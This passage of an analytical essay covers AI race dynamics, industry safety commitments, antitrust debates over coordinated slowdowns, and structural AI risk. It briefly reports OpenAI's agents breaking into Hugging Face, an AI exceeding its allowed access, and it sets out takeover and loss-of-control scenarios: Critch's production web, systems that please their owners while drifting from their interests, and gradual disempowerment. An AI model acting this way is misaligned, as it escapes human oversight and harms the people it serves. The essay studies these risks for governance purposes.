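| **Shared upside** | a rises from 5 to 7 | p is above 50% |
| **Low exposure** | b rises from 0 to 2 | p is below 50% |
| **Low advantage** | c falls from 6 to 4 | p is above 50% |
| **Shared downside** | d falls from 1 to −1 | p is below 50% |

Trust encourages cooperation only once shared upside or low advantage makes care the best reply to a careful rival. If low exposure and shared downside make care the best reply to a careless rival, each developer wants to do the opposite of what it expects from the other, and the likely result is that one is careful and the other cuts corners. Askell and colleagues noted in footnotes that more trust reduces cooperation in games of this kind.

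The factors work better in pairs than alone. The fine of 2 in the opening section works because it lowers both c and d. If customers paid 2 more for a careful developer's product, that would have the same effect by raising both a and b.

Real developers also interact repeatedly, so B can respond to A's last choice, but only if it can see what that choice was. Trust then means that A expects B to copy that choice, whether it was to take care or to cut corners. With the original payoffs, A does better by taking care if B matches its choice more than 60 per cent of the time, the same threshold as for the program that plays against an imperfect copy of itself.

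Two of the four strategies that Askell and colleagues proposed help developers see what their rivals are doing. Developers could gradually open more of their work to outside scrutiny as others did the same, for example by explaining release decisions or letting visitors in. They could also do safety research together, as long as they complied with antitrust law. The other two strategies were to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do, and to reward high standards, perhaps with early access to new computing power.

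Askell and colleagues knew that industries do not always regulate themselves well. They compared two American schemes, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Responsible Care has the weaker reputation, and they suggested that this may be because a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful sanctions.

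The model assumes that each side knows whether the other has cooperated, which is a weakness when applying it to any agreement. Companies can invest more or less in safety and may disagree about what they promised. If the promise is vague, a rival cannot tell when to retaliate.

### What developers and governments built

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that shares safety research and good practice. Its members work on joint projects, but the Forum does not enforce standards and cannot fine a member that neglects safety. That month and again in September, President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

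The commitments that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to say what level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Although all the companies made this promise, each set its own limit and judged for itself whether it had crossed it. The governments that hosted the summit had no power to punish a breach.

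The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act binds developers that sell in Europe whether they sign or not. For the most capable models, signatories commit to assessing and reducing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

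In the two-developer table, a fine of 3 per cent would not remove the incentive to cut safety. A developer that cuts safety alone takes 8 points of the market, so the fine would be 0.24 points. Cutting would still bring 5.76 after the fine, compared with 5 for being careful. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market may therefore deter developers more than the fine.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and in August both published the results. This was closer to the openness that Askell and colleagues had recommended. Anthropic found that some OpenAI models complied too readily with harmful requests, and OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Neither company had to repeat the exercise or act on the results, but it showed that close competitors could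 examine each other's products without giving up their own secrets.

American states meanwhile began to impose legal duties on developers, whereas the Seoul commitments had been voluntary. According to Crowell & Moring, several states require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. In October 2026 California enacted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, which matters because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may look for a lenient one.

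### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on risk reports and published safety plans.

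Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Critics replied that the change removed a clear limit. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI systems, feared that danger might now rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic also no longer promises to pause when rivals are close behind, which is when the old pledge mattered most.

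This case tests the 2019 argument about as directly as any single case can. Askell and colleagues predicted that competition would make developers invest less in safety, and that developers would hesitate to be careful if they expected no one to reciprocate. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on safety, yet it gave this reason for withdrawing its best-known safety promise. Its new condition also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' finding that the leader can take more precautions as its lead grows.

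The case is weaker evidence about motives, because a company that simply found the pledge expensive would have offered the same explanation. Competition also does not always prevent a developer from slowing down alone, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development that summer.

Anthropic's need for a lead before stopping at its own limits also counts against the voluntary remedies. By February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was in its third year and the Seoul commitments were almost two years old. Anthropic would have had less need for a lead if it had trusted its rivals to stop at their limits.

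### The call to slow down together

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then asked for rules that would bind all developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in July senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They called on the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development. That month OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which made the subject harder to put off.

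On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) summarises it as a call for the industry to deliberately slow capability development until safety research could catch up. According to the news agency ANI, his plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each developer, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators could tell each developer whether its rivals were keeping their promises, which the Seoul commitments had not done.

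The coordination on pace soon led to legal trouble, as Amodei had foreseen. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes his request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies for agreeing to slow down. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption was much broader than the waiver Amodei had requested.

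President Trump preferred what he called "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (called SpaceXAI in the lawsuit) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the monitoring, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

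Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor and no single method of testing. It also doesn't require companies to publish their results. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. For now, the accord resembles Responsible Care more than the nuclear scheme, because no regulator backs the auditing. It also omits the main proposal of Amodei's essay, since it does not address how fast companies may develop AI.

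In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The group first met at the end of that month to discuss how existing laws could apply to AI. Its report is due in about early February 2027.

### A race model of the accord

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan tried to estimate how much it matters that the accord does not regulate the speed of development. In Gan's model, three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for making its systems more capable, devotes 5 per cent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the final value of all three. Arriving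 earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

Going slower helps because safety research continues in the meantime, so developers know more by the time they reach each dangerous level. But every extra month also exposes them to the systems they already have. A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by enough, and Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For N competing developers, the hurdle is

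N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly cost of receiving profits later, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 per cent a month.

If one rule set the same research share for all three developers, the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25 per cent. One of them would still win the prize, so the group would gain nothing from speed. The group would also count the whole hazard, whereas a single developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds.

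| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three developers race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Common rule, no limit on delay** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one developer adopts the slowest pace by itself, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. By Gan's formula for the prize, the slow developer's chance of winning would drop from a third to about 1 per cent. Both sides of the argument about Anthropic's pledge can cite these figures, because a pause by one company would ruin its commercial prospects but, in the model, still make everyone safer.

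The accord does not require any level of spending on safety, but it might lead developers to work harder on it. If each raised its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. This is a slightly larger improvement than if a single developer nearly stopped. The developers would use part of the added safety to go faster, raising their research share to 75 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

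Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that competing developers would spend 50 per cent on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption. The model is more informative about how the race would respond to different rules, but those results also depend on the inputs. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, developers would not choose the assumed 50 per cent however strong the competition.

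The developers in this model cannot change their research share along the way, so unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they cannot reward a rival for slowing down. This model also leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which helps explain why the ideal rule is so extreme, with less than a thousandth of computing power going to capability research.

Gan finds that if every developer immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the common pace without any rule requiring it. But Gan acknowledges that in practice developers publish late and keep some research secret, and that what they publish reaches foreign rivals. Immediate publication would also give new abilities to people who want to misuse them.

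### The antitrust objection

The subscribers who sued object to companies agreeing to slow down together, which they say would give customers less for their money and "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company deciding by itself to go slower. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Public agreement with an essay falls short of a contract to slow down, but the complaint also cites the employees' July statement.

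That statement also weakens the plaintiffs' case. They argue that a competitive market allows for responsibility, but employees at the leading developers said competition was the reason they could not slow down alone. Askell and colleagues had explained in 2019 why this problem is hard to handle under antitrust law. A price war is also a collective action problem, since every seller would prefer higher prices, and antitrust law exists partly to keep sellers from solving it. When developers compete at the expense of safety, the public can be hurt too. An agreement to slow down would leave subscribers worse off in some way but might protect everyone else, so the verdict depends on whose losses the court counts.

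Current and former officials mostly doubted that developers needed an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their replies. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any developer that had a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the *Washington Monthly*, and proposed a structure for safety talks without an exemption.

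Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyber threats. By analogy, one developer could warn another about a new jailbreak. But the statement covered technical data, not prices, output or strategic plans, so Mondaq doubts that it settles whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The officials' reassurance is convincing for shared tests and warnings, but much less so for the agreement that Gan's model favours. Gan thinks the model supports treating rules on the pace of research differently from deals on prices or output, but does not claim to show that an exemption would be harmless.

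In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included a question for its contributors about whether coordinated slowing was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. A law that set the pace of development would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers who obey a statute have not made a private agreement.

### Who gains from a shared standard

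A statute would not answer the complaint that shared standards protect the leading companies. An audit costing 5 million dollars would hardly affect a developer with sales of 10 billion, but it would take a quarter of the income of a start-up with sales of 20 million. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted a barrier against newcomers. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, comparing an AI regulator to the DMV, the American vehicle-licensing office known for its queues. He expected models to wait in long lines for approval while China ignored the rules.

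Fortune answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation, much as Askell and colleagues had said of medicines. According to Lawfare, Amodei answers the complaint about newcomers by saying that rules should exempt smaller companies that do not work at the frontier, which would protect the start-up in the example. But a regulator would have to revise the boundary often, because exempt developers can catch up, and the best open models were already only six or seven months behind the leaders in cyber capabilities. Neither reply addresses Sacks's point about China, since a national standard leaves foreign competitors free to race.

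The race models also make entrenchment look less harmful than its critics assume. In Gan's main case, two developers race more slowly than three, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers and 81 per cent with four or five. A leading company could use these figures to defend almost any barrier to entry, but the model does not include prices, so it cannot show how having fewer suppliers would affect what customers pay.

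Under the accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If Congress or a state later turns their work into law, developers who were not at those meetings will have to follow rules that their largest competitors wrote.

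## Structural risk as a third kind of harm, from 2019

Discussions of AI risk had mostly looked for faulty systems or malicious users, and competition that keeps developers from slowing down is neither. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science, and Allan Dafoe, then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this approach misses a great deal. They wanted people to also ask how AI changes the conditions in which people compete, and how those conditions affect the way people build and use AI.

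### Causes further back

Asking whether a harm was an accident or misuse focuses attention on the last step before it, where a system behaved unexpectedly or a person used it badly. Remedies such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for the culprit then address that step too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain of causes was often much longer, which would give people more places to intervene.

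Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. According to one prominent account, interlocking timetables meant a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a very large war. The trains ran as designed, and on this account many of the governments were trying to defend themselves. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

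Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what would have had to be different to prevent the harm. For misuse, a malicious person would have needed other motives or less access to the technology, and for an accident, an engineer would have needed more patience or skill. The structural perspective is useful when changing any one person's behavior would have left the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

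### Nuclear weapons and an emergency brake

A nuclear power deters attacks by keeping some weapons that would survive a first strike, for example on hidden submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might weaken this protection. If AI improved how a state collects and processes data, the state might learn to track submarines and missiles that used to be safe. Its rival would fear losing these weapons in a surprise attack and might escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

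Invented numbers can illustrate the pressure to strike first. Suppose a full nuclear strike does 100 units of damage to the country it hits. While both countries' weapons are safe, a country that strikes first also suffers 100 units, because the other side retaliates in full. It therefore does better to wait unless it is certain of an attack. Now suppose AI lets an attacker find and destroy 40 per cent of the other side's weapons, so that retaliation does only 60 units of damage. If p is the chance that the rival will attack, a country that waits suffers 100p units on average, so striking first leads to less damage when p is above 60 per cent. If an attacker can destroy 90 per cent of the weapons, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Each government also knows that the other is doing the same calculation, so if one grows more afraid of an attack, the other has reason to as well.

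The war that followed might not involve AI at all, and the tracking software would have worked perfectly. Replacing one government with a more peaceful one might not help much, because the rival country could not be sure of the new government's intentions. The two countries would need a remedy that changed the situation for both, such as an agreement not to track each other's submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was. They saw a similar danger in computer security, where states may break into each other's networks early if AI helps attackers more than defenders.

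Existing incentives in turn affect how people build AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, which Raji and Dobbe used to show the importance of a company's safety culture. The car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that feature off. They feared an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

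Within a country, legislatures and courts can change such pressures through regulation and liability, but no comparable authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, an American defence official, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that, in addition to engineers, AI policy needed historians and social scientists, since many of them study how bad outcomes can occur without anyone wanting them.

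### Getting what people can measure

A month later, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described how a whole society might lose control of its future without any single disaster. Its first part starts from the difference between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and working out whether he should. A machine can learn to persuade him by trial and error because it soon gets feedback on which messages work, but it can't learn in the same way whether he should vote for her, because that depends on what kind of society he wants and whether she would help create it.

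Christiano thought machine learning would make quickly measurable goals much easier to pursue, but would help less with other goals. He expected people to use measurable substitutes for what they wanted, and powerful systems to exploit the difference. For example, a city might judge its housing repairs by the number of complaints. Software could reduce complaints by sending plumbers sooner, or by learning which replies make tenants give up.

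In this scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people would notice such problems for a while and improve the measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for people to correct, so they would leave the corrections to machines, whose work they would again have to judge by something measurable. States that tried to stop the process would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would get richer, and informed observers would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong.

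The decline might not look gradual from outside. In the comments on his post, Christiano told Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, that this stage could be brief and that drawing attention to it was misleading in that sense. He had focused on it because it contained the last moments when people could still have prevented the outcome.

Christiano's story has no villain, and the damage in it is spread across many organisations. But he was describing what happens if people fail to solve "intent alignment", which means making an AI system try to do what its user wants. On his account, better alignment research would therefore remove much of the danger.

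### The production web

Andrew Critch put more of the blame on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), he told several versions of a story about an economy that gradually stops needing people.

The scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several companies use it to build assistants for managers, and managers find that the software can do almost their whole job, including settling conflicts between staff. Companies that don't use the software fall behind, so they adopt it too.

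The most automated companies negotiate faster than the others and increasingly trade with each other. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of them then develops an assistant for engineers, which can also improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

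People still get plenty of cheap goods. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they need to understand what is happening. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Courts cannot easily help, because antitrust law relies on a consumer welfare standard and consumers are doing well.

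By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which machines can do without, until humanity dies out.

Critch then changed the details of the story but kept the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries attract business with looser rules, and the stricter ones must either relax theirs or lose importance.

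Critch used the term "robust agent-agnostic process" (RAAP) for what these versions have in common. A RAAP involves many agents and tends to play out regardless of which agent carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead without changing where the group ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explained that roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, account for the outcome better than the particular agents who fill them.

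Competition sustains the production web by rewarding companies that produce faster and removing slower ones. Critch counted the neglect of safety in a development race as another such process. As complementary remedies, he recommended giving every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He also thought some robust processes could be useful, such as competition among private regulators to find better ways of controlling AI.

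### Would an aligned system warn its owners?

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano doubted that any of this would happen to people whose AI systems were well aligned. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully and trade with the others, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who want to stay alive. He asked why an automated chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned system should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

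Critch answered that the board would already have given up those conversations. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even if it warns that it will then serve the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch named antitrust law as one obstacle. Five years later, antitrust law was also an obstacle for developers who wanted to slow down together.

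Christiano replied that such a system is plainly misaligned. He saw a system that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants as a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. A system that is very slightly off on each decision can end up far from its owner's wishes after a million decisions, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

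Some of this is a dispute about a word, but they also disagreed about how much a company loses by looking after people. Christiano thought it loses very little. He supposed that everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and one cautious owner saves only 95 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, the cautious owner's share of it has fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the owner's wealth has grown by a factor of

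10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

so the share has fallen by only about a third, which supports his point even better. Critch accepted that the cost of supporting people is tiny in the long run. He thought that ignoring their values could still bring a decisive advantage early on, when companies and countries were copying whatever worked fastest.

Christiano kept asking for a concrete mechanism. Critch believed that the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate with each other and overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano saw no reason why manufacturers would cooperate better than their governments, since an American manufacturer usually loses by giving its best ideas to a Chinese one. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That explains an ordinary trade deal, but not why such deals would leave out the owners, which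 is still the weakest part of his argument.

Shulman added that aligned advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that they and everyone else were about to die. Only a few governments would need to agree on a response, he argued, and they had avoided nuclear war under similar conditions. Critch, who was less confident, put the chance of human extinction this century from a race to the bottom between two or more cultures at 10 per cent or more, compared with at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power.

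The disagreement is therefore about whether owners could keep using aligned systems and still compete, and whether they could reach an agreement once they had been warned. Christiano expected alignment research to make more difference than technical research on cooperation, while Critch wanted new researchers to work on how to reach such an agreement. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for a newsletter, thought the story needed failures of both alignment and coordination and would stop being plausible if people fixed either, and Critch agreed.

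A warning is also useful only while people can still act on it. In a December 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared widespread delegation to AI to hiring 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humans. He said people could not then undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose undoing it.

### Why institutions serve people now

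Four years after Critch's post, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offered a more general explanation of why people have influence to lose. It argued that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these systems depend on people. People influence them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues thought this unplanned influence might be more important, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a world without it.

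In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of economic output, and pay for labour has been about 60 per cent for more than a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them get by doing useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to do more complicated ones. If AI can do the complicated tasks too, a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Income would then go to whoever owns the machines, or even to AI systems that effectively own themselves, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people need.

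Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Suppose a state collects 80 billion dollars a year from taxes on wages and 20 billion from taxes on profits. If AI takes over nine tenths of paid work and profits grow tenfold, it collects 8 billion from wages and 200 billion from profits. Its revenue has roughly doubled, but less than 4 per cent of it depends on its citizens' work, so the state has little financial reason to educate them or keep them healthy. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens. Automated police and soldiers would remove another limit on the government, since human ones can refuse an order or let a government fall.

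The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their communities failed. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other, a harmful idea might survive without benefiting anybody. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that the character entered the training data of later models, and even some models from other companies reproduced it after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence for machine culture because people did most of the spreading, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that the harm was small.

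They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable or even get richer while they control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot reliably meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because supplying them is no longer profitable.

### When one remedy weakens another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines and giving everyone an income would move the problem elsewhere. Citizens who live on state payments lose their economic power over the government and come to depend on it. If people ask the state to protect their culture from AI, it gains more power over what they read and believe. If voters get more power over the state instead, whoever can shape their opinions gains influence.

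Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising that help them automate further. The tobacco industry similarly used its wealth for decades to influence public policy and social attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues think automation can increase this way without AI systems conspiring, since companies, governments and individuals each have their own reasons to use more AI.

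This part of the argument strengthens Critch's reply to Shulman, because it explains why a government might lose its reasons to protect people just when they need protection. But the feedback does not make this outcome inevitable. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they still have much political influence in many democracies. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, helped by the strong institutions it already had. These examples suggest that people can keep political rights after the economic reason for granting them has weakened, although both pensioners and Norwegians live in societies that still depend on human work.

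*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with a similar 2025 account by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This matters because if progress stopped while a third of all tasks still required people, those people could strike, and would still spend their wages and pay taxes. The objection is weaker against the claim that influence depends on being needed, because some of that influence would fade even if AI stopped well short of replacing everyone.

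Kulveit and colleagues say that drift can occur while every AI system follows its local instructions. Christiano's old objection applies here too, since he would expect a well-aligned system to warn its owner if the owner's instructions were bad for them in the long run. The objection is weaker when owners profit from the drift, because a system that serves them faithfully need not protect the people who lose. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the drift.

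### Whose job it is

In 2025 Google DeepMind published its technical approach to AGI safety, which lists four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. DeepMind left structural risks out of scope. It explained that the category is much broader than the others, so each risk often needs its own remedy, and that these remedies often require new norms or institutions, which a developer is poorly placed to provide.

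These reasons are better than those in the early agendas, because DeepMind named the gap and explained why it was not addressing it. They also fit Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view that no single agent can do much about a structural cause. However, Critch had warned in 2021 that technical researchers were leaving such processes almost entirely to the humanities and social sciences. He thought engineers could help by building tools for negotiation and by studying how groups of learning systems behave. A developer is also one of the competitors, so it can at least support rules that would bind both it and its rivals.

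### Too wide to measure?

DeepMind's complaint about breadth is fair. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along six dimensions and bases its account of gradual loss of control on a disempowerment scenario. It classifies this risk as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, but as "variable" on the other three dimensions, including whether humans or AI systems cause it. It also traces one path from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to live. That path is specific enough to study, but it covers only the economic part of the scenario.

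Researchers also draw the boundaries of structural risk differently. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call mass unemployment, concentrated power and similar effects "systemic risks". They put development races in a separate group of "risk amplifiers", although competition was central to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea. They note that an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks found many that did not fit cleanly into one category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that one could keep the term "structural risk" for risks where structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would then be vague.

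Calling a harm "structural" can also affect who gets blamed. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Shah observed that people still blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no person or organisation did wrong. A company could welcome that suggestion after a disaster. An investigator should be able to report both that Uber's engineers worked under competitive pressure and that they switched off a brake.

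Specific mechanisms are more useful for research than the broad category of structural risk. An analyst can estimate how many submarines would survive an attack with and without AI tracking, or how much market share a company loses by keeping people in charge of its decisions. An estimate of structural risk as a whole would have to combine these and other unlike quantities, and the total would probably have little use.

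Kulveit and colleagues made the most concrete proposals for measuring the loss of human influence. For the economy, they suggested tracking the separate shares of output that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggested tracking how much widely read or watched material people still create, and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. Several of these measures would require companies to reveal how they make decisions.

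Even good figures could mislead. A manager who approves every recommendation from a program would still count as the decision-maker, and labour's share could fall while wages rose. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a simplified model in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first because the remaining workers become more productive, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. A government that watched only wages would see good news for most of the time in which it could still act.

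## Delegation by many people to many systems, the ARCHES agenda of 2020

A year before Andrew Critch described the production web, he co-wrote a research agenda for a world with many owners and many AI systems. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) set out 29 directions for technical research and asked how each could help humanity avoid extinction. Krueger was at the Université de Montréal, and Critch had moved from MIRI to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

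ARCHES did not try to prove that extinction was likely, or that researchers should rank it above other problems. It included research directions that could do harm, because leaving them all out would have produced "a very empty document", and it listed possible harmful side effects under each direction.

### Losing control without a superintelligence

In "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)" (CHAI, 2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry. The change must also be one that people could not stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to try. Critch and Krueger describe prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come first.

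A technology may not need great intelligence to become prepotent. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that copied themselves and used up resources quickly enough might overwhelm people in the same way. A technology could also become prepotent by outperforming the world's scientists and engineers combined, or by persuading nations to give up control of their resources.

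Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as an "AI system", regardless of who built the units or whether they cooperate. An economy of automated companies could therefore be prepotent even if each company alone were easy to stop. With this definition, they drop the single-project framing's assumption that power would gather in one system.

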